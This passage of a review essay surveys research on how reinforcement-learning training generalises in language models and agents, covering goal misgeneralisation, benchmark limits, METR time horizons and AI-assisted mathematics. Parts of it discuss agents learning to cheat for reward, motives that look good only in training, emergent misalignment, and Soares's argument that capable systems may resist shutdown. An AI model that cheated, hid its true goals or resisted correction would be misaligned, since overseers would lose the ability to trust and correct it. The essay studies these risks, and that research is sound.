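| The two skills separately | 35.2 | 28.2 | 24.1 |

Reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions then nearly doubled the second copy's scores in all three columns. The same training barely helped models that had reached a similar starting score by fine-tuning on a small share of the combined questions, so the starting score alone can't explain the gain. Models that had learned only one of the two skills did not generalise well either. When the second copy instead received more fine-tuning on the combined questions, it did best on familiar chains, but on chains with an unpractised relation it scored less than half what it did after reinforcement learning.

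In the repeated-attempts test, the copy that had learned the skills separately still benefited from reinforcement learning at 512 attempts. For the copy fine-tuned on combined questions, the original model caught up by 32 attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can produce either result, depending on what the model has learned beforehand.

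The results of Ni and colleagues and of Cheng and colleagues are compatible if reinforcement learning helps only when the model already succeeds occasionally. Cheng and colleagues' model already answered 24–35% of combined questions, so it regularly earned rewards for joining the two skills, whereas Ni and colleagues' model never did. A model therefore seems to learn new combinations only if it has already learned the parts, sometimes joins them unprompted, and receives a reward that depends on joining them. When a model has already practised the whole task, reinforcement learning mostly makes its existing solutions more likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable order of training problems can take a model beyond its original abilities. That would fit this account, since training on easier problems can enable a model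 to solve a harder one occasionally.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a new skill. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a test with 512 attempts will miss the ability 95% of the time, so even Cheng and colleagues' result doesn't show whether training created a skill or made a very rare one more common. Either change helps an agent that has one chance to book a flight. The distinction matters more for predicting how far training can extend a model's abilities, and the evidence on that is limited. Cheng and colleagues used models of at most 3 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that training at larger scale, with many rounds of interaction, might produce different results.

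### Moving an agent to a new environment

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), agents trained by reinforcement learning in one text environment and then took tests in four others. The environments were WebShop (finding a product that fits a description), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making items as in the game *Minecraft*), ALFWorld (household chores) and BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world). The table gives the average scores, out of 100, of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters:

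| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, training added 41 points in the environment the agent was trained in and 3.4 points in the others. A 3-billion-parameter model showed much the same pattern.

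The average includes some large gains and losses. Practice with a search engine raised the shopping score by 18 points. The untrained agent tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, while the trained one searched for the key details and picked them out of the results. Training in BabyAI cut the shopping score by almost two thirds. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent had come to rely on that list, which most of the other environments don't provide.

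Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found mostly losses. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and four environments: ALFWorld, WebShop, SciWorld (experiments in a simulated laboratory) and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box across a grid without getting it stuck. The untrained model hardly ever succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so in the main comparison they first gave it some training in WebShop and then fine-tuned it on examples from every environment except Sokoban. The table shows its success rates, in per cent, before and after reinforcement learning in a single environment:

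| Then trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | – | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | – | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | – | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | – |

All twelve scores in unfamiliar environments fell, so better transfer in this study means a smaller loss. The household environment resembles the laboratory most closely, since both involve finding and handling objects in several rooms. But success in the laboratory fell further after household training (to 10.0%) than after training on the grid puzzle (to 13.0%).

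Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how much text an agent must process and how long its plans must be. A typical description of the puzzle ran to about 3,100 characters, compared with 1,600 for the household environment. Plan length is a less convincing explanation because the averages were close (44 and 42 steps). WebShop also had the shortest plans but did the least damage to the laboratory score. With only four environments, many other differences between them could also explain the ranking.

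They therefore tested the amount of text directly. In half of the training episodes, they added irrelevant details to the agent's observations, such as the colour of a wall. This improved the combined score in unfamiliar environments in all six comparisons, by 6% to 43% in relative terms. After household training, laboratory success was 12.5% with the extra details and 10.0% without. After puzzle training, the details made no difference to the laboratory score. This test is better evidence than the ranking, although most scores in unfamiliar environments stayed below their starting level.

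The two studies may disagree partly because Liu and colleagues' agent started with more skills that it could forget. Its abilities in the shop and the laboratory came largely from recent training, so the fall in those scores probably reflects forgetting as much as a failure to transfer. The comparison between the grid puzzle and the household environment then shows which kind of training better preserves existing skills, but not that either environment taught the agent any laboratory work.

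The fine-tuning stage also affected what the agent forgot. Puzzle training cut the shopping score from 34.4% to 15.0% without fine-tuning, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with it. The fine-tuning examples did not include the puzzle, and shop training cut the puzzle score from 14.1% to 9.0% with fine-tuning but left the score almost unchanged without it. Fine-tuning thus seems to protect the skills it covers and weaken those it leaves out. Liu and colleagues also found that agents kept more of their abilities in unfamiliar environments if they reasoned in writing before acting.

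### Adding more training environments

If narrow training transfers poorly, training in more environments is an obvious remedy, and AI laboratories have invested heavily in it. The controlled evidence so far covers only a few environments. Xi and colleagues trained agents in two environments, one after the other, and tested them in the remaining three. The second environment sometimes helped a lot. For example, agents trained in WebShop gained a further 10 to 16 points in TextCraft after training in another environment.

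The choice and order of environments mattered, as did their number. An agent trained in TextCraft scored 38.3 in WebShop, but this fell to 23.0 after further training in BabyAI, so the habit of relying on a list of actions lowered performance even in an agent that had first trained elsewhere. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave scores 16 points higher in TextCraft and 10 points higher in ALFWorld than the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that this order worked better because it went from easy to hard, as BabyAI gives detailed feedback and SearchQA gives very little.

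Agents mostly kept their earlier skills after training in a new environment. One that trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 86.3 in WebShop, compared with 86.5 before, and did slightly better in TextCraft than an agent trained only there. Training in all five environments in turn worked about as well as mixing them from the start. That experiment shows that one agent can hold several skills at once, but it used every environment for training and so could not test transfer to a new one.

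Two or five environments are too few to reveal a threshold like those in the toy experiments on task diversity, even though each environment contains many tasks. Tasks in the same environment share commands and error formats, so adding more of them may do little to prepare an agent for a different interface.

### Why benchmark gains can mislead

Most reports of progress rely on benchmarks, fixed sets of problems that developers usually divide into a training split and a held-out test split. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, checked how much a gain on the test split shows by also training models directly on that split, which would normally be cheating. They measured the relative advantage of doing so:

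$$\text{gap} = \frac{P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}}$$

Both scores are for the test split, *P*_test after training on that split and *P*_train after training on the training split. A large gap means that seeing the test problems in advance helps a lot. The table gives the results of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on three maths benchmarks, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Before training | Reinforcement learning, training split | Reinforcement learning, test split | Fine-tuning, training split | Fine-tuning, test split |
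|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 42.0 | 64.2 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 75.4 | 79.0 |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 23.5 | 36.8 |

The gap was practically zero for reinforcement learning and about 35% for fine-tuning on MATH, calculated as (64.2 − 42.0) / 64.2. The fine-tuning results are a poor guide to what imitation can achieve, though, because all but one of these scores are lower than before training.

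Chen and colleagues conclude that the test problems are too similar to the training problems for success on them to show much about how a model would do on less familiar ones. Another possible explanation is that reinforcement learning stored few answers, since the model still got about a quarter of the MATH test problems wrong after practising on them. If the training mainly made existing abilities more reliable, it would hardly matter which problems the model practised on, or how many. A tenth of the MATH training problems was indeed enough to reach 73.6%. Under either explanation, a gain of 5 points on unseen problems from the same benchmark is weak evidence that the model's abilities now extend further.

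Average scores can also hide differences. Chen and colleagues sorted MATH problems into five difficulty levels and trained a separate model on each. The models had nearly the same average score across all levels, but those trained on hard problems also did well on easy ones, while those trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones. The harder the level, the greater the advantage of having trained on it.

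In Xi and colleagues' environments, easy tasks were much better preparation for hard ones. Training only on easy shopping tasks raised their 7-billion-parameter agent's score on hard shopping tasks from 17.4 to 77.5. Easy and hard purchases are made in the same shop, so an agent can learn most of what it needs from the easy ones, whereas solving a hard maths problem may take an idea that no easy problem contains. The amount of generalisation that a test on harder cases requires can therefore vary greatly between domains.

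## Which pattern is learned when several fit the training data

A learner that has stopped memorising may still have learned something other than what its designers intended. Suppose the maze agent trains on 10,000 mazes that all have the exit in the top right corner. It can earn every reward by finding a route either to the exit or to the top right corner. Both are general procedures that work in new mazes with the exit in that corner, but they lead to different places when the exit is elsewhere.

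More exactly, let *S* be the set of situations that come up in training. If two policies choose the same actions throughout *S*, they earn the same reward in training:

$$\pi_1(s)=\pi_2(s)\ \text{for all } s\in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad R_{\text{train}}(\pi_1)=R_{\text{train}}(\pi_2)$$

Outside *S*, the two policies can differ in any way. This is true of every reward function, so a designer who rewards exactly the right thing still has the problem. An ordinary held-out test doesn't reveal the difference, because the test mazes come from the same generator and have their exits in the same corner. Which policy the agent learns must therefore depend on something besides the reward, such as the design of the network or what it learned earlier. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) make the same point about neural networks in general in *You Are What You Eat*, and so argue that standard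 testing is not enough to show that a widely used AI system is safe.

### The coin that moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem with CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it with the coin in random places it could reach. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

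A success rate alone can hide this failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 ordinary levels still collected the moved coin in 59% of levels. A baseline agent, used to measure how often a player gets the coin in passing, collected it in 55.5%. The trained agent's small advantage may come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Changing just 2% of the levels made agents much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and changing more levels helped further. With 2% of the levels changed, an agent that always runs right would lose very little reward. A coin is worth 10 points, so if the agent picks up 55% of the moved coins by accident, it loses an average of 0.02 × 0.45 × 10 = 0.09 points per level by missing the rest, less than 1% of the maximum. Adding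 ordinary levels had closed the generalisation gap in the earlier CoinRun experiments, but it could not have had this effect, because running right and seeking the coin earn the same reward on all of those levels.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to seek them anywhere in it. Agents in mazes needed more varied training. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and the agents kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Letting the cheese appear in a larger region around the corner during training helped, but agents still used location as a guide until the region was quite large.

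### Competence and goals can extend separately

The CoinRun agent still ran and jumped skilfully in the altered levels, but it did not pursue the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. When a memorised solution fails, by contrast, the agent usually does nothing sensible.

Langosco and colleagues illustrated the difference with policies that all reach a fixed goal from a fixed start on a small grid. One policy reliably walks to the goal's old position when the goal moves. Another has memorised the path, so it gets stuck when the start moves. A third reaches the goal from any start.

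To tell such cases apart from behaviour alone, the researchers compared two explanations of a path τ. The first is that the agent is heading for some square, and the second is that it follows an arbitrary fixed rule for moving. They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation if reward is low and, on average,

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$$

where each side averages the probability of the path over all goals or all rules of that kind. The method gave a probability above 99.9% that the policy walking to the old position was pursuing a goal, and about 7% for the memorised path. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

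They also argue that an agent's goals can misgeneralise only if its training is varied enough, since otherwise it would memorise sequences of actions instead. Varied training, the usual remedy for memorisation, therefore makes goal misgeneralisation possible. This may be more harmful than the accidents caused by an agent that breaks down, because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use all its skills to do so.

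### What makes one pattern win

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn the unintended goal when it is easier to learn than the intended one. It may be easier because it depends on features that are simpler for the network to detect, or because it gives the agent something to aim for more often. For example, an agent can run right without recognising a coin. However, the experiments did not separately measure how hard each goal was to learn.

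In another game, agents collected keys to open chests and were rewarded only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Some also tried to reach the pictures of keys that showed what they were already carrying. An agent must collect a key before it can earn a reward from a chest, so pursuing keys gives it an earlier target than pursuing chests.

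Two parts of one agent can learn different patterns from the same reward. The CoinRun agent had a critic, a component that estimates future reward and helps to train the policy. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. When the researchers made that wall passable, the policy ran straight through it in all 114 cases. Apparently, the policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to predict reward for reaching the wall.

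It is hard to predict which feature a network will learn most easily. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour rather than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* found that its maze agents tended to follow shape rather than colour.

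### Predicting an agent's choices from its training

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* also offers a way to predict such choices. Its agents trained to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, and many then trained on a different object. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which one it reached first. Nothing in training had taught the agents to choose between these pairs, but their choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores.

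The agent kept its values from the first stage after the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and the new feature gained less value than it otherwise would have.

The researchers reproduce these effects with a method they call latent policy gradients. It describes an agent by ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, instead of the network's 4.8 million weights. In the simplest version, the value *v* of an object is the sum of the numbers for its colour and its shape. If it is the only object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability *e*^*v* / (1 + *e*^*v*). Training raises the two numbers for the goal until its value reaches a ceiling, 1/τ:

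$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - v}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}\,\phi$$

Here *w* is the list of ten numbers, and φ has a 1 for each of the goal's two features and a 0 for every other feature, so ‖φ‖² is 2. If the ceiling is 4, an agent that trains on a red cross and then on a blue cross changes as follows:

| | Red | Blue | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
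| After the blue cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The blue cross starts the second stage with a value of 2 because the agent already values crosses. It needs only 2 more points to reach the ceiling, and colour and shape get one each. This leaves blue with a value of 1, whereas training on a blue cross alone would have given it 2. If this agent now sees a red ring and a blue ring, it should choose the red one about *e*^(2−1) = 2.7 times as often, even though its latest training was entirely with blue.

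The full method allows for agents learning some features faster than others, and for training on one feature changing the value of another. A single set of 57 constants covers all 298 agents in the study. Constants fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that used only the last stage did worse, so earlier training matters. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full method, so the order matters less. The study used one network design, one kind of maze and one training run per agent, so other systems may need a different model.

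### Why early habits grow

An agent can also begin reinforcement learning with habits it already has, as language models do after pretraining. Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, used a toy model in 2026 to explain why the more common of two equally rewarded behaviours tends to win. The agent chooses behaviour *i* with probability *pᵢ*, which depends on an adjustable score θᵢ. Each step of training changes the scores according to

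$$\Delta\theta_i \propto p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where *rᵢ* is the reward for that behaviour and *r̄* is the current average reward. Suppose the agent uses method A 30% of the time and method B 10% of the time, both for a reward of 1, and fails the other 60% of the time for a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.4. The score for A rises in proportion to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and the score for B in proportion to 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. A is no better than B, but the agent uses it more, so training reinforces it more and its lead grows.

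Chance can have the same effect. If A and B start out equally likely but the agent happens to try A more often in the first few steps, A may come to dominate. With a penalty on change, Ni and colleagues' formula for the best possible result would instead keep A and B at three to one, so such a penalty should weaken the effect.

An agent's early habit may not last if another behaviour earns more reward. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest work earns an average reward of 0.8, because the agent can't solve every task, while cheating always earns 1. An agent that rarely cheats at the start learns to work honestly first, but switches to cheating with enough further training.

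Geodesic applies the same reasoning to motives. Suppose one motive leads to good behaviour everywhere and another does so only in training. Both earn the same reward in training, so whichever is stronger at the start tends to take over. The training curves look identical either way, and the difference appears only in new situations. Geodesic stresses that the toy model doesn't prove that language models behave this way, but cites an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues that found similar learning in language models built to have a mixture of behaviours. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the problem that a model can produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons, and uses CoinRun as one example.

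### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a language model on examples of insecure code can make it misbehave in ways unrelated to programming, such as giving harmful advice or deceiving people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The examples fit at least two patterns, writing insecure code and behaving badly in general, and the second applies to far more situations.

One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and later training changes which of them it plays. If so, the fine-tuning doesn't have to teach each kind of misbehaviour separately, because it strengthens a tendency the model already had. However, Wen and colleagues found that the effect can differ between checkpoints of the same model.

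OpenAI researchers found that narrow training can also have broad benefits. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write realistic conversations that test 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with these conversations and rewarded responses that showed the traits. They trained a comparison model on the usual data alone, using the same amount of computation.

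The model trained with the trait data did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of honesty, safety and similar qualities. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model did significantly worse on 3. On the 16 evaluations based on real use of OpenAI's products, the average gain was 3.6 points.

A stricter test used trait data from health conversations only. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On one of these, which uses coding tasks that can be passed only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Advice about medicines and an impossible programming task have little in common on the surface, so this is good evidence that the training affected a shared tendency, such as honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that their evaluations may depend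 on the same few tendencies as the training data. In that case, the evaluations cover new subjects but test the same kind of behaviour as the training.

When the model was rewarded for showing the traits, it improved significantly on seven of ten representative evaluations. When it was trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions, it did not improve significantly on any of them. The same conversations could therefore teach the model different things, depending on the reward.

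More frequent refusals explain only part of the improvement. The trained model refused more often than the comparison model, both in the alignment evaluations (23.9% vs. 13.2% of requests) and on everyday requests (2.7% vs. 1.5%). But in cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

Both findings concern how a model tends to behave, and tendencies may extend to new situations differently from abilities. Xi and colleagues' agents, for example, gained little on average outside the environment they trained in. One possible reason for the difference is that a shopping agent still has to learn how a new environment works, whereas a model that can already answer honestly may only need to do so more often.

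### Whether competence extends further than goals

*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) argues that as AI systems become more capable, their competence will extend much further than the goals people tried to give them. Very different training tasks all teach a system to form accurate beliefs and make good plans, because the same logic underlies success in each. Soares compares this to a well that systems slide into from many directions. A system could use this competence for many different goals, and nothing comparable pulls it towards the ones its designers want. A highly capable system may also resist shutdown and other restrictions, because they interfere with almost any goal it might pursue.

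Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving descendants, so humans evolved appetites for food and sex, which helped them survive and reproduce. Humans later learned to do things none of their ancestors had done, such as landing on the Moon, but they did not adopt reproduction as their goal, and they invented contraception.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a more recent essay, also argues that a model can correct false beliefs more easily than bad desires. Suppose training leaves a model with a false hunch that answers to logarithm problems usually begin with 2. When its bridge design fails in a simulation, it can trace the error to the hunch and stop trusting it. If training instead leaves it with a slight desire to make people dependent on it, no failed calculation will reveal the mistake. The model will judge that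 desire by its other desires, which may be flawed too.

A commenter on Soares's essay disputes the comparison with evolution, arguing that natural selection acted directly on behaviour, whereas an AI system can learn a model of the world and a measure of what is good separately, then use both to plan. With the world model, it can test plans for situations that never came up in training. The commenter concludes that intended goals should extend to new situations better in such a system than they did in evolution, but not nearly well enough to solve the problem. The measure of what is good is still hard to learn, because human preferences are complex and the examples may contain systematic errors.

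Another reply is that a system may learn to solve scientific problems without learning, at about the same time, to pursue goals so consistently that it avoids being shut down. Even if the two abilities have the same basis, one could develop much earlier than the other. Similarly, matter and energy are equivalent, but the huge amounts of energy that industry produces have not enabled people to create large amounts of matter.

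The experiments support parts of both positions. CoinRun shows that an agent can remain competent in new situations without pursuing the intended goal, but also that a few well-chosen training levels can largely fix this. That fix works only if designers know which two patterns to separate. The health experiment is evidence against the idea that good behaviour never extends far beyond the training situations. But Soares said in advance that good performance by current systems on moral questions would not be reassuring, because the prediction is about systems that go far beyond their training. Soares admits that this makes the prediction hard to test before such systems exist.

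Competence doesn't extend automatically either. The transformers that could not combine unpractised facts had no way to detect and correct their errors, so the argument about self-correction applies only to systems that check their results and learn from them. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how independently AI systems will work. As long as people keep judging a system's behaviour, they can correct its goals as well as its skills. A system that learns alone still gets feedback on whether its code runs and its experiments work, but not on whether it is pursuing what people intended.

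## What the strongest systems of 2026 do on unfamiliar work

In most of the experiments so far, researchers knew what their networks had trained on, so they could tell which test cases were new. Nobody outside the leading AI companies can do that for the strongest models, because the developers keep most of the pretraining text and reinforcement-learning tasks private. When one of these models does well on a task, it may have reach, meaning that a procedure it learned elsewhere also works here, or its training may have covered the task by including the same problem or a very similar one.

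Suppose a company sells the maze agent in a sealed box, and a buyer tries it on 50 mazes from a puzzle book. It escapes from all 50. If the company trained it on the same book, the buyer has learned almost nothing about how it would do on a maze drawn by hand. How far a success supports reach depends on how likely that success would have been with coverage alone:

$$\frac{P(\text{reach}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{coverage}\mid\text{success})} = \frac{P(\text{reach})}{P(\text{coverage})}\times\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{reach})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{coverage})}$$

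Suppose, for example, that an agent with reach solves a puzzle-book maze 90% of the time and one with only coverage solves it 80% of the time. A success then multiplies the odds that an agent has reach by only about 1.1. If the chances on a problem that nobody has ever solved are 30% and 1%, a success multiplies the odds by 30. A failure on that problem changes the odds much less, multiplying them by about 0.7, because an agent with reach would usually fail too.

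An unsolved problem is therefore the best test when a model can solve it, because no text contains the answer. Tasks written after a model's training also rule out copying, although a new task can closely resemble hundreds of old ones. Experimenters can also ask a model to find a method as good as one that people discovered after its training data ends, which gives them a human result for comparison. In all of these tests, the model may have already learned every part of the answer and only needed to combine them, though some of the small transformers that learned made-up facts could not do even that.

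### A proof that nobody had written

The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous of the problems that AI helped to solve in 2026. It dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for large enough *s* is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

Mathematicians extend this function to nearly all complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½. One consequence is a limit on how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. If *N*(*x*) is the number of primes up to *x*, and li(*x*) is a standard smooth estimate of it, then for every *x* above 2,657

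$$|N(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

There are 78,498 primes below a million. The estimate is about 130 too high, well within the permitted error of 550. No number of such checks proves anything about the next number, so a learner could not have reached a proof by absorbing more examples.

The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's language model Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in the newsletter *AI #196* (2026). That version is in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, so we know the proof is correct. Claude could not have recalled the whole proof, because people had long tried and failed to prove the hypothesis.

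Lean accepts familiar and original steps alike, so its acceptance of the proof doesn't show how many of the steps are new. A proof can combine techniques that have each been in the literature for decades, as many celebrated human proofs do. The proof's length doesn't show originality either, since the first version was about 230 times as long as it needed to be. To find out how far Claude went beyond known techniques, experts would have to trace the main steps back to earlier work. The result also doesn't measure what the model can do alone, because it produced the proof with a mathematician.

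Even if every part turned out to be known, this would be very different from the playback policy. Most of the difficulty in a problem like this is choosing which of many thousands of techniques to combine, and in what order. Mowshowitz also describes further proofs that followed quickly, some from Google. A little-known paper that nearly contained the answer might explain a single success, but that explanation gets less plausible with each new proof.

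### How METR measures the length of a task

Mathematical results of this sort are rare, so many people look for a steadier measure of ability to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model should succeed half the time.

To estimate it, METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the results, which has roughly the form

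$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. If β were 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. The human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than someone who knows the code.

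The smooth curve also doesn't show how sharply results differ between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So something other than length decides most of these outcomes. Training may have covered some of the tasks and not others, or the tasks may differ in difficulty in ways that human working time doesn't capture.

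*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. METR measured these on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, because its older set gave unreliable results above 16 hours. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

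The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If the human times were all off by as much as individual people differ from each other, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. Counting the people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28–47%.

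Doubling a model's time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI relates to the time it takes a human. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

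A more basic difficulty in judging reach is that long tasks can be entirely familiar. METR's older tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and AI companies have strong reasons to train on such work. Models do better on MirrorCode, another set of programming tasks, than on METR's own. According to the essay *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, METR suggested that MirrorCode's tasks may be easier for models because they come with precise specifications, or because companies already train on similar ones. The scores alone can't show whether models succeed through reach or coverage.

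### Work that no program can mark

METR's latest tests also include tasks on which success is a matter of judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and in another they rated philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models rated arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so these results show a lower starting point, not a fixed limit.

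Designing a useful evaluation is hard for recent models, even though their training text presumably includes hundreds of papers that describe evaluations. The evaluation has to measure something that METR's researchers want to know and can't already measure, and only they can say whether it does.

Records from inside AI companies give a view of more ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish real research tasks without help:

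| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates also varied by the kind of work, from 79% on tasks that involved monitoring training runs to 35% on launching them and 25% on writing the code that runs finished models.

These agents succeed about half the time on tasks of two to four hours, which puts them far below a 27-hour horizon. Naam makes a similar comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. Naam puts that length at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after generously adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam concludes that the benchmark charts badly misrepresent what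 AI can do.

That seems too harsh on METR, which warns that its tasks are much cleaner than real jobs and that a long horizon doesn't mean a model can do a professional's daily work. Part of the discrepancy also arises because a company's own researchers know their code and so need less time for the same task than the people METR hires. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of up to ten. That would leave a factor of three or four, which could come from unclear goals, unfamiliar in-house tools or errors in the benchmark figures, which are extrapolated here rather than measured directly.

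Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested whether models could take over its own work. Its staff gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the verdict was "not yet".

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which Epoch published in October 2026, describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each model had to invent a new way of training language models after pretraining. For comparison, the researchers used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO had come out too recently for either model to have read about it. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, no internet access and a strong existing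 method to beat. The models had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

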